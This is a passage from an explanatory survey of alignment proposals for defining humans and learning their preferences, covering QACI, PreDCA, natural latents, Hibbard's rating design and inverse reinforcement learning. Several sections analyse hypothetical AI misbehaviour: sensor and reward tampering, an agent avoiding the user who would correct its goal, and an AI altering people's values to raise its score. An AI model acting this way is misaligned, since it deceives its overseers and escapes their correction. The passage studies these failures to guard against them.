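Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people can reason properly only in air of a certain composition, and slowly go mad in any other air without anyone noticing. If the AI considered many possible atmospheres, most versions of the person would be mad, and the AI would ignore the sane one. ARC therefore adds a preference for conditions like those people are adapted to. This is reasonable, but it reintroduces a substantive claim about human beings into a definition that was meant to avoid such claims.

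Christiano has also acknowledged a difficulty with asking people to judge their own future. Someone late in the chain might realise that an early decision was a mistake, but might not want to report it, because they would probably not exist in a world without that mistake.

Other researchers have tried pointing at data instead of a brain. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, who worked on this at the alignment research group Orthogonal, express one such scheme entirely in mathematics. Roughly, a user receives a file containing a question and later produces a file containing an answer. The AI has to work out what the answer file would have contained if the question had been different, and it can use the result to decide what to do.

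A file is much easier to identify than a person. The figure of 330 bits for a cubic metre at a particular second implies that the observable universe has had about 2^330 such places. The chance that a random 1,000-bit file has also appeared by accident in any of them is about 1 in 2^670. But people copy files, so the definition also has to specify which copy counts, and the AI's model of physics has to be good enough to find it.

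*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues that this is easier than telling an AI to make diamonds, since that would require a definition of "diamond" that still worked after any change in physics. Orthogonal accepts that the scheme gives power to the user. If the user wanted diamonds more than anything, the AI would make diamonds. The definition is short because it leaves everything to one person, including who else counts as human.

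### A definition that fits any agent

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has tried to do without human-specific concepts. She proposes a mathematical procedure that takes a description of any agent, such as a brain scan or a record of behaviour, and returns the agent's utility function. The agent could be a human, an animal, an alien or another AI. Designers would only have to define "agent with a given utility function", because an AI could work out the details of human life for itself.

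In an early version, Kosoy defined an agent's utility function as the one on which the agent would outperform the largest share of randomly chosen agents. A strong chess player is better than nearly all random programs at winning chess games, but no better than most of them at moving pieces to dark squares, so under this definition the player's goal would be to win.

A critic pointed out that a sufficiently detailed utility function can fit any behaviour. Someone might have a strong preference for stepping off with the left foot whenever they see a deodorant advertisement on certain Tuesdays. Kosoy replied that her utility functions rate whole possible worlds rather than individual choices, but agreed that simpler ones might need more weight. PreDCA, an alignment proposal that she put forward in 2022, includes such a weight. In bits, the score of a candidate utility function is:

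score = log₂(1 ÷ share of random agents that do at least as well) − length of the utility function

This is the same trade-off as in the example with a million objects. A longer utility function has to earn its extra length by explaining more of what the agent does. With invented numbers for the chess player, it might look like this:

| Candidate goal | Bits of success explained | Length in bits | Score |
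|---|---|---|---|
| Win games | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Win games in under two hours | 1,020 | 320 | 700 |
| Make exactly the moves the player made | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Lose games | 0 | 300 | −300 |

The third goal fits the player's behaviour perfectly but scores zero, because stating it takes as many bits as it explains. The first two are tied. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises such ties as a general objection, with the example of a tennis player who may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. It argues that goal-directedness isn't an objective, measurable property, and that such scores only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. A tie could matter a great deal if a powerful AI pushed one of the two goals to an extreme, though it might not matter to someone choosing a chess partner.

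The procedure leaves out everything specific to human beings, which would make up most of an ordinary definition. It does assume, among other things, that people have something close enough to a utility function for it to find. Kosoy compares people to a chess program that uses quick rules of thumb when it is short of time. Its moves aren't always the best, but it still makes sense to say that it is trying to win. Her critic replied that nothing known about the brain suggests a consistent utility function hidden behind inconsistent choices. A preference for simple explanations also can't, by itself, separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

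The procedure also has to be given the right agents. Linsefors's design used a similar general description of a person, but relied on people to identify one another. PreDCA uses another short criterion, looking for agents that existed before the AI and could have prevented its creation. This would include the AI's developers and possibly many other people, but probably not babies, who could hardly have prevented it. PreDCA is a theoretical design, and no computer can calculate the exact quantities in its formula.

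### Concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has developed the natural abstractions hypothesis, which is that different minds in the same environment tend to form the same concepts. If "human" is such a concept, a capable AI will already have it, and designers only need to indicate which of the AI's concepts they mean. Choosing one of a million concepts takes 20 bits, so in the ideal case 20 well-chosen labels would be enough. Yudkowsky's count of 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts would matter much less, because nearly all of them would be concepts that no mind forms.

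Everyday experience supports some version of the hypothesis. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down what a word could mean. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's.

In their set-up, two agents called Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each explains these parts by a "latent", a quantity that the agent never observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

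- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the latent, one part of the world gives her no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough on its own to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any moderately sized portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, the movements of molecules in one portion give practically no information about those in a distant one.

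Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent that meets the mediation condition for Bob. Both parts of the world reveal Alice's latent, so it is information they share. Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. Bob may think about the gas in different terms, but whatever he uses to explain the connection between its two portions will determine the temperature.

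They also proved that nothing weaker would guarantee this. Bob could use the first part of the world itself as his latent, because once he knows it, it gives him no further information about the second part. Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from the first part alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second part alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

The guarantee still applies when there are small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, unless the coin is nearly fair. After seeing the second batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty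 about that result.

A weaker kind of natural latent is easier to find. It requires only that once someone has seen one part of the world, the other part adds no information about the latent, whereas the stricter kind requires each part to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that wherever the weaker kind exists, the stricter kind also exists, with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood later found a flaw in the proof. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that the error in one step could grow without limit, but that numerical evidence still favoured the conclusion. In 2026 Lorell, working with language models, proved the result in the proof-checking language Lean, with errors at most 1,771 times as large.

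Others soon reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95. The size of the factor matters for a yes-or-no concept like "human", which never involves more than one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the weaker latent's errors add up to 0.01 bits. A factor of 1,771 then allows errors of almost 18 bits in the stricter latent, which guarantees nothing. A factor of 96 allows almost a full bit, which is hardly better, while a factor of 2 would allow only 0.02 bits.

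A natural latent doesn't always exist, and it isn't clear that "human" is one. Suppose the two parts of the world are a video of someone and a sample of their blood. Either would normally be enough to tell that they are human, so redundancy holds. But mediation fails, because age and sex affect both the video and the blood. A latent that met both conditions would also have to include at least age and sex, so designers would still have to say which part of it they meant by "human".

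The theorems also assume that the agents agree about how likely different observations are. In a world without convincing androids, a video is enough to identify a human. If an AI built a few million convincing androids, a video would no longer be enough, and the most natural concept might group humans and androids together. Armstrong's panguens changed the concept of a bird in the same way. The theorems guarantee that an AI can translate today's concept if it is natural, but not that people would want the AI to keep using that concept after the AI had changed the world.

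The AI also has to match words to latents, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge is hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a worst case, in which a familiar human concept is such a complicated function of the AI's internal workings that identifying it takes more bits than the AI's whole predictive model. A short pointer to the concept would then be impossible. Worse, a search for one might find a different concept, such as "what people would call human", which would be simpler for the AI to represent but open to deception.

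The report also suggests a way to keep the pointer short even when the concept is complicated. To find "diamond" in an AI that thinks only in terms of quarks, a designer could say that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and come from the earth's mantle. These few facts might pick out a single concept in the AI's model, which the designer could then test against everything else people know about diamonds. Humans could similarly be described as descending from earlier humans, using language and burying their dead. It is difficult to exclude the concept of what people believe about diamonds or humans, because that concept also passes every test people can think of.

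## How could an AI read people's preferences from a model of them?

An AI that had found the humans in its environment model would still need to know what they want. In 2012, Hibbard published a design in which the AI shows each modelled person a possible future, asks for a rating between 0 and 1, and tries to bring about futures with high ratings. He set out a longer version in 2014 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

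Modelled people can judge an enormous number of specific cases, most of which they would never think of if asked to write down their values. They don't have to explain their ratings. Designers don't have to understand how the model works inside, as long as it answers questions as the real people would.

### A first agent that only watches

Hibbard divides the work between two agents because it is unsafe to let a powerful AI act before it has learned human values. The first agent observes people and builds an environment model, but never acts in the world. The second acts, and designers start it only when they think the model is accurate enough.

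The first agent needs a single equation:

environment model = the program q with the largest value of P(h | q) × φ(q)

Here h is the history of observations and actions so far, and P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in that history. The last term, φ(q), is the program's starting weight, which is smaller for longer programs.

Suppose the agent has observed 1, then 0, then 1. A program that produces a 1 with 80% probability at each step had a 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 chance of producing this history. A program that lists "1, 0, 1" was certain to produce it. In the 2012 version, each extra bit of length divides a program's starting weight by four. The list therefore ends up with more weight than the other program if it is one bit longer (0.25 against 0.128), but less if it is two bits longer (0.0625 against 0.128).

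A model of people should include how they respond to an AI, so something has to supply the AI's actions in the history. Hibbard uses many surrogate agents for this. Each one talks with a single person and never with the other surrogates, so none of them can build a model of society as a whole. The first agent watches all these conversations and everything else people do.

Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The history is already complete when the agent looks for the best program, so no report can change it to fit the program better. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with its report, so it can't choose a report for its effects.

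The proof is sound for the ideal agent in the equation, but it doesn't cover the program that the agent finds. Christiano's hazards arise in that program, since the shortest program that fits a record of human behaviour might contain other agents with their own aims. The computing power needed to find the best program also grows exponentially with the length of the history, so any real system would have to approximate it. Hibbard describes the surrogates as safe AIs of about human level, so his design assumes that somebody has already built such AIs.

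### Why the goal refers to the model

If the second agent took its score directly from its sensors, for example by counting the happy faces in its camera images, it could get a perfect score by putting a picture of happy faces in front of the camera. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensor readings, and argued that many kinds of agent would choose to use it.

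In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed calculating the score from the agent's environment model instead. He compared this with his concern for his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was satisfied because he believed they were resting in the kitchen, not because of anything he could see or hear.

One of his examples works like a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its setting for four time steps, and then a fair coin decides the next setting. At each step the agent guesses the setting at the next step, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It has a sensor that shows the switch's setting, but it can also make the sensor show whatever it chooses.

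| What the agent does | Average score if guesses must match the switch | Average score if guesses must match the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the switch | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Controls the sensor | 0.5 | 1 |

Hibbard gives two average scores for an agent whose goal refers to the switch in its model. If the agent watches the switch, it knows the next setting three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it takes control of the sensor, it loses track of the switch and is right only half the time, so it averages 0.5. If the goal referred to the sensor instead, the agent could make the sensor agree with every guess and would score 1.

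The agent keeps its sensors accurate because it needs them to predict a world that involves chance. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would neither gain nor lose by deceiving itself.

Designers have to write a goal of this kind before the model it refers to exists. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", but the learned model might contain nothing that matches the description, or several things that do. The AI can also make mistakes. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent thinks a pistol is a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

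Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this by example and had no general proof. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the method succeeds. The main requirement is that the rule for calculating the score interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might record 90% confidence that the switch is on as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule written for the first model would reward the opposite of what its designers wanted if it were applied to the second.

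This matters for Hibbard's AI, which keeps relearning its model. Asking modelled people questions in ordinary language should reduce the problem, because the words of the question stay the same however the model stores its beliefs. But the AI still has to find each person again in every new model.

### Present selves and future selves

In the simplest version of the design, the AI runs its model forward to a possible future and asks each person there to rate their recent experience. The model involves chance, so the same person might give different answers. The AI combines them as follows:

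rating = sum of (probability of each answer × that answer) ÷ total probability of getting an answer

For example, a modelled person might answer 0.8 with 60% probability, answer 0.5 with 30% probability, and fail to answer in time with 10% probability. Their rating is then (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ 0.9 = 0.7. The AI averages everyone's ratings to get a score for the future.

This version repeats the error of the 2001 proposal, because the AI could raise its score by altering people. Hibbard's repair is to have people as they are now rate the future. The AI uses two copies of the model, one at the present moment and one that has run forward. It turns the second into a simulation with pictures and sound, which a modelled person in the first copy explores before giving a rating. The difference between the two versions is:

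original score of a future = average rating by people as they would be in that future

repaired score of a future = average rating by people as they are now

An invented case has three people and two futures. In future A, the AI helps them, and in future B, it alters their brains so that they are always satisfied.

| Future and raters | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
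| A, present or future selves | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B, future selves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, present selves | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An AI using the original score would choose B, by 1 to 0.7. With the repaired score it would choose A, by 0.7 to 0.1. The AI also weights each future by its probability, so the repair discourages it from taking risks with people's minds. An action with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B would get 0.76 under the original score, which is more than the 0.7 for a guaranteed A, but 0.58 under the repaired score, which is less.

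The repair removes the AI's most direct reason to alter people, but the AI could still alter them as a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues studied agents that judge the future by their current reward function, the rule that calculates their reward. They showed that such an agent has no reason to corrupt later versions of this rule if the rule is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. People's values aren't private, because they affect what people do. Suppose people today give high ratings to a future with clean rivers, but most of them would vote against the tax that pays for it. The AI could get the clean rivers by changing people's values so that they vote for the tax.

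*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about systems that choose what people see online. It argues that altering a user changes how the world develops, not how the system calculates its reward, so three of the solutions Everitt and colleagues discuss don't apply to these systems. Hibbard's design has one further protection, because the present selves would give a low rating to a future in which the AI had manipulated them, but this works only if they can recognize the manipulation.

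### Whose ratings count, and for how much

At first, the people on the designers' list give the ratings, and Hibbard suggests that they later admit others by consensus. Some of them will have died by the time the AI updates its ratings. As in his 2004 design, the dead still count, with the lowest possible rating, which is 0 here. Suppose that three people give ratings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. If the third person died and came off the list, the average would rise from 0.53 to 0.75, and the AI would have a reason to let unhappy people die. If the dead person counts as 0 instead, the average falls to 0.5. The fall is small because that person's rating was already low, and the death of someone whose rating was already 0 would make no difference. The ratings of the living are a better safeguard, since the living would presumably give low ratings to a future in which the AI let people die.

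Because parents answer for their young children, a parent of three controls four ratings. This may be reasonable for next year, but it is odd for a future in which the children are forty. A child who was five when the AI froze everyone's ratings would never get to answer for herself.

Limiting every rating to between 0 and 1 gives each person the same maximum influence, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote". A person's influence on the choice depends on the differences between their ratings, so someone who rates every future the same has none. This also means people can gain influence by exaggerating. A person who honestly rates two futures at 0.6 and 0.5 could report 1 and 0 to have ten times as much effect on the choice between them. If people understood the system, a good model of them would presumably reproduce their exaggerated ratings.

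A plain average also allows large gains for some people to outweigh the misery of others. The philosopher John Rawls argued for giving priority to those who are worst off, and the AI could follow a strict version of this by scoring each future by its lowest rating. Hibbard considers this but chooses a compromise, applying a function f to each rating before averaging. The function rises more slowly as ratings get higher, so raising a low rating adds more to the score than raising a high one by the same amount. He doesn't specify the function. The table below uses f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x² with invented ratings, and each rule gives the highest score to a different future.

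| Future | Ratings | Average | Lowest rating | Average after applying f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 0.9, 0.2 | **0.70** | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | **0.77** |
| E | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.67 |

Hibbard rejects using the lowest rating because if a single person rated every future 0, all futures would get the same score and the AI would have no basis for choosing between them. He also doubts that any society would accept an AI that worked only for its least contented member. But the choice of f determines how much the AI sacrifices for the worst off, and the design doesn't specify how steep f should be. In 2019 Hibbard called this part "a hack" and added that there seemed to be no good theoretical answer.

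Equal weights are also a political choice. A company's AI could weight each person's ratings by the number of shares they own, or the list could contain just one person. Hibbard calls the design "extremely intrusive", because the AI has to know everyone well enough to predict their answers. He suggests letting people opt out in two ways. They could refuse to talk to a surrogate but still let the AI model them from a distance, probably less accurately. Or they could refuse to let it model them at all, but then they would have no ratings and would depend on everyone else's compassion.

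### Would the ratings rule out the worst outcomes?

Hibbard admitted that he couldn't prove the design safe, but he thought it would at least prevent human extinction. He argued that every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum, so an AI with this goal would never cause it.

Muehlhauser had already disputed this idea in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange of messages that ended a few months before Hibbard's paper came out. He pointed out that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some people would prefer extinction if it ended all suffering. The second objection is weak if people's ratings are averaged. If 1% of people gave extinction a rating of 1 and everyone else gave it 0, its score would be only 0.01.

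The first objection is more serious, because nothing can score below 0. If people gave extinction a 0, a world of endless torture could not score lower, and the AI would have no reason to prefer extinction to torture. To rank the torture lower, people would have to give extinction a score above 0. Hibbard replied to Muehlhauser that he claimed only that a range of adequate solutions exists, and that he worried more about AIs that serve a small group of people.

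A low rating for extinction also doesn't stop the AI from risking it. Suppose that life as it is scores 0.7, a better life scores 0.8, and extinction scores 0. An AI that maximises the expected score would accept any risk of extinction below 12.5% in exchange for the better life, since 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. Few people would agree to that. They could express their caution by rating the two lives 0.990 and 0.991, which would lower the acceptable risk to about 0.1%. But Hibbard's AI asks people only how good a future is, not what risks they would take to get there, so they have no reason to choose their ratings this way.

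### Can the AI trust the modelled answers?

Hibbard expects a powerful AI to predict people's ratings well, because long-married couples can often predict each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences. But couples learn this from ordinary life, while the AI needs ratings of futures that nobody has experienced. Designers can check a predicted rating of next week by waiting a week and asking the person, but they can't check a rating of life in a transformed world this way.

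Even small errors in the model matter when an AI searches for the highest score. Suppose that real people would give each of a million futures a score of 0.5, and that the model's errors are random with a typical size of 0.1. The model would give about 0.99 to the future with the largest upward error, and the AI would prefer that future to another that people would actually give 0.8.

Hibbard expects averaging over many people to smooth out inconsistencies. If the errors for 10,000 people were independent, the typical error in the average would fall to 0.001, and the luckiest future would appear to deserve only about 0.505. But as with Linsefors's voters, the errors may not be independent, because one model predicts everybody. For example, if the model overestimated how much people enjoy being looked after, averaging over more people would not remove that error.

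How the AI presents a future could also change its rating. The second agent supplies the program that turns the future into pictures and sound, and each modelled person explores only a short period at the end of that future. In future B, they might walk through a pleasant town with contented people and never learn that the AI had altered everyone's brains. If all three gave it 0.9, it would score higher than future A.

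The AI rates every time step, so the surgery would get a rating too, but that may not be enough to make people reject future B. If the surgery took up one step in a hundred and got 0.1, and the other 99 steps got 0.9, the average would still be 0.892. People would need to see how future B came about and treat everything afterwards as spoiled.

Hibbard concedes that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, but thinks that people as a group would still recognise a catastrophe. That seems right for famine or war, which anyone can see, but less convincing for a loss of freedom or a change in character, which might not show in a brief visit. Letting people explore the future and choose where to look, as Hibbard proposes, should work better than showing them a film that the AI has edited. Designers could also present each future in several ways and treat any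 large difference between the ratings as a warning.

Hibbard would test any advanced AI in a simulated world before letting it act. The AI's goal would refer only to the simulation, and the simulation would finish before anyone looked at it, so the AI couldn't bargain with the testers or otherwise respond to them. People could then see what kind of world the AI was steering towards. Designers could also use the tests to compare real people's ratings of these futures with the ratings given by the models of those people. But the real people would have to judge futures that an AI had selected to be appealing, which is the problem with siren worlds.

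### Is it worse to freeze people's values or to update them?

The AI should periodically model people's present selves again and use their new ratings. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world to follow the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that keeping outdated values is a bigger risk than letting the AI's goal change.

If the AI expects future ratings to count, it has a reason to alter people. If it cares only about present ratings but its designers have programmed it to replace them later, it has a reason to disable the replacement.

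Everitt and colleagues analysed the second problem in a simple grid world. Their agent should collect diamonds, but it starts with a faulty goal that rewards rocks. Passing a human user corrects the goal, and the agent can also change the goal itself. They compared three designs:

- An ordinary reward-seeking agent changes its goal so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its current goal, and takes into account that the goal may change, avoids the user and collects rocks.
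- An agent that judges the future by its current goal, and plans as if the goal will never change, doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

In Hibbard's original equations, the AI plans as if every later action will serve the current ratings, as the third agent does. It might therefore accept new ratings without resistance. Hibbard later changed the equations because they couldn't measure the benefit of improving the AI's own computing resources. In the new version, the AI learns from its past which actions led to high ratings, using people's latest values each time.

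To stop this AI from altering people, Hibbard adds a filter. It compares how people rated a stretch of history just before an action with how people at later times rate the same stretch. If the later ratings are higher, the action may have changed people's values in its own favour, so the AI gives it a value of 0 and learns to avoid similar actions. Designers would choose one of three tests, which are that no later rating is higher, that the later ratings are no higher on average, or that they show no upward trend. Here is how three invented actions would do if the rating beforehand was 0.60:

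| Action | Later ratings of the same history | None higher | No higher on average | No upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a calming drug in the water | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Repairs a bridge | 0.58, 0.61, 0.56 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Builds schools | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The filter blocks the drug, but it also blocks the schools if educated people come to appreciate their new lives more. Hibbard himself hopes that AI will improve education and that this will change people's values. The strictest test can even block the bridge because of an ordinary fluctuation in mood. An action that changed people's values without raising their ratings would pass all three tests.

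A better filter would need to take into account why people had changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences change in different ways over time, and that only some of the changes seem to reflect better moral reasoning. If someone's early answers were hasty and their later ones considered, an AI should follow the later ones, but the answers alone don't show which were hasty and which were considered. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents such cases mathematically with a family of reward functions, which may score the same event differently. It shows that existing alignment techniques may reward an AI for questionable influence over people. In the three-person example, future B scores 1 by one set of values and 0.1 by another, and the mathematics alone can't determine which set should count.

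Recent work also raises concerns about both options. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI following a snapshot of people's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values, but that one judged only by how well it satisfies preferences could succeed by shaping what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations end up in its later training data, so its users become more alike and it serves them less well. Hibbard's AI could create a similar loop by modelling people who had lived with its decisions for years.

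Freezing values seems safer over a short period but worse over a long one. People living under outdated values would at least notice the problem, and could correct an AI that didn't resist. If an AI had changed people's values, they might not want to correct it. This favours keeping ratings fixed by default and updating them only when people deliberately decide to, although the AI might still try to influence that decision.

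Everitt and colleagues also discuss using the values that people would have developed if the AI had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Values could then change over time, but the AI would gain nothing by influencing them. However, it would have to predict how the world would have developed without its influence, which gets harder the longer it has been acting. It might also ignore anything people came to value because of what it taught them, even if they had good reasons.

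## Can preferences be learned from what people do and say?

Hibbard's AI asks modelled people to rate possible futures. Most researchers have started from something simpler, a record of what real people do, choose and say. A good enough record would let an AI predict people accurately, but it wouldn't show which of their actions were mistakes, so the AI couldn't determine what they want.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning by starting with the actions and searching for a reward function that would explain them. If a driver keeps taking a longer road with less traffic, the AI might infer that the driver minds traffic more than distance. An AI that has learned the driver's goal can pursue it in new situations and do better than the driver, whose mistakes it would repeat if it only copied the driver's actions.

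To get from actions to goals, the AI has to assume something about how well people choose. Early methods assumed that people choose perfectly. A common later assumption is "noisy rationality", which means that people usually choose better options but sometimes slip at random:

chance of choosing an option = e^(value of that option) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all options

If a doughnut is worth 1 more than an apple to a noisily rational person, they take the doughnut about 73% of the time. But many human mistakes aren't random. Someone trying to avoid sugar may still take the doughnut nine times out of ten. An AI that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that this person values the doughnut about 2.2 more than the apple.

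### One choice, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational people are. They describe a person as a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good judgement, biases and errors. If π stands for everything the person would do in every situation, then:

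p(R) = π

The AI can observe only π. This doesn't determine p and R, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't determine either number. For example, suppose that someone always takes the doughnut when offered a doughnut or an apple. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for doughnut | Reward for apple | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the food with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | They want the doughnut |
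| Takes the food with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | They want the apple and always choose wrongly |
| Takes the doughnut whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | They have no preference and act from habit |
| Takes the sweeter food | 0 | 1 | They want the apple but give in to temptation |

An AI couldn't work out what a person wants just by watching them for longer. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, every reward function is possible, because the person's planner (the process that turns rewards into actions) might ignore rewards and produce the same behavior whatever they are.

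Suppose an AI must serve this person one of the two foods, and that rewards range from −1 to 1. Whichever food it serves might be worth −1 to the person while the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin would reduce the expected loss to 1, half of the maximum, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general result that whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

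In a shorter account of the theorem, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses a different one. The switch might be like coercive brain surgery, which overrides what the agent wants. It might instead release the agent from an annoying social obligation or change what the agent enjoys. The agent behaves the same way in each case, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the outsider has harmed or helped it.

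### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They show that this measure doesn't single out the right explanation.

Their argument starts with any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, including the pair that a sensible observer would choose. A few short instructions can turn this pair into others that fit equally well:

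- **Opposite goals:** reverse every reward, and have the planner reverse them back before using them. The behaviour stays the same, and the program becomes only slightly longer.
- **No goals:** run the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour, then replace the planner with one that always produces this behaviour. The reward can be zero for everything.
- **Perfect rationality:** give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner just takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

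These instructions work on any pair that fits, including the shortest. If the shortest pair took a million bits and the instructions took 200, each of these odd explanations would need at most 1,000,200 bits. By the same reasoning, "wants the doughnut and chooses well" is about as simple as "wants the apple and chooses badly".

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the odd ones. They argue that the sensible one contains information that isn't in the behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to specify how much of each payment was due to bias, and so how much a rational person would have paid. Such judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and people sometimes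 change theirs after hearing an argument.

If the sensible explanation took 1,050,000 bits, a rule that halved an explanation's weight for each extra bit would give it almost no weight. The doughnut example shows on a small scale why the sensible explanation might be longer. The explanation based on temptation has to specify what tempts the person, whereas the explanation based on habit only has to repeat what they did.

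### How much does an AI need to assume?

The theorem shows that an AI needs more than behaviour and a bias towards simplicity to find good explanations of what people do. It doesn't rule out that people have preferences or that some explanations are better than others. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are premises about what people want, or how they err, that cannot be learned from behaviour alone.

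The proof is also limited to reasonable programming languages, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation has the one-character code "0". An editor's note on Armstrong's account adds that the proof is specific to this measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to keep models simple, although the editor expects those to be insufficient too.

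A commenter on the same account thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning the commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm, which seems a good reason to reject any reward function that favours the self-harm. Armstrong replied that rejecting particular reward functions is easy, but a huge number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter answered that each test excludes large groups of bad reward functions, and that machine learning could generalise from a reasonable number of examples.

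Another commenter suggested assuming that the planner is much better than random at getting what the person wants. The commenter admitted that this tends to pick out simple intermediate goals. An AI might conclude, for instance, that people who work hard for money want only money. The editor pointed out that the assumption could also be false. If human activity were making a terrible future more likely than random activity would, the AI would have to infer that people wanted that future.

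The sandwich example works well against perverse explanations, such as that people always choose the opposite of what they want. It helps much less in choosing between sensible explanations, because someone who wants the doughnut and someone who gives in to temptation would both make the sandwich. Most disagreements about what people really want are between sensible explanations, so an AI would most need further assumptions to settle those.

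### What a label adds

Annotated data can supply some of these assumptions, but a label is also behaviour. If someone says "I wish I'd taken the apple", a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want would fit that remark too. The remark becomes evidence of a preference only when designers decide that the AI should treat it as sincere. Different kinds of data call for different decisions:

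| What the person provides | What the AI has to assume | What it might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the doughnut | People usually choose what they want | They prefer the doughnut |
| Later calls this a mistake | Second thoughts are more reliable than choices | They prefer the apple |
| Rates the doughnut 8 and the apple 6 | People use the scale consistently and consider more than taste | They prefer the doughnut, by two points |
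| Says which of two recorded days went better | People compare days by a rule the AI knows | It depends on the rule |
| Smiles while eating the doughnut | Smiles show enjoyment, and people want what they enjoy | They prefer the doughnut |

Designers can also build in the assumption that people have a particular weakness. Mindermann and Armstrong mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose programs infer people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. With this assumption, an AI can learn about preferences from more of what people do. If the person who takes the doughnut also walks home by a longer route that avoids the bakery, the AI has some reason to think they would rather not eat doughnuts. Without the assumption, the longer walk could just mean that they enjoy walking.

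### Changing the question to fit the learner

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models, people compare examples of a system's behaviour. A program then searches for a reward function that would explain their answers. This requires a "preference model", a rule that connects what people value to how they answer.

The most common rule is that people prefer whichever example contains more total reward. Another is that they prefer the example with less "regret", meaning its decisions were closer to the best available. These rules can give different answers about a lottery, because winning brings more reward than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision even if it won.

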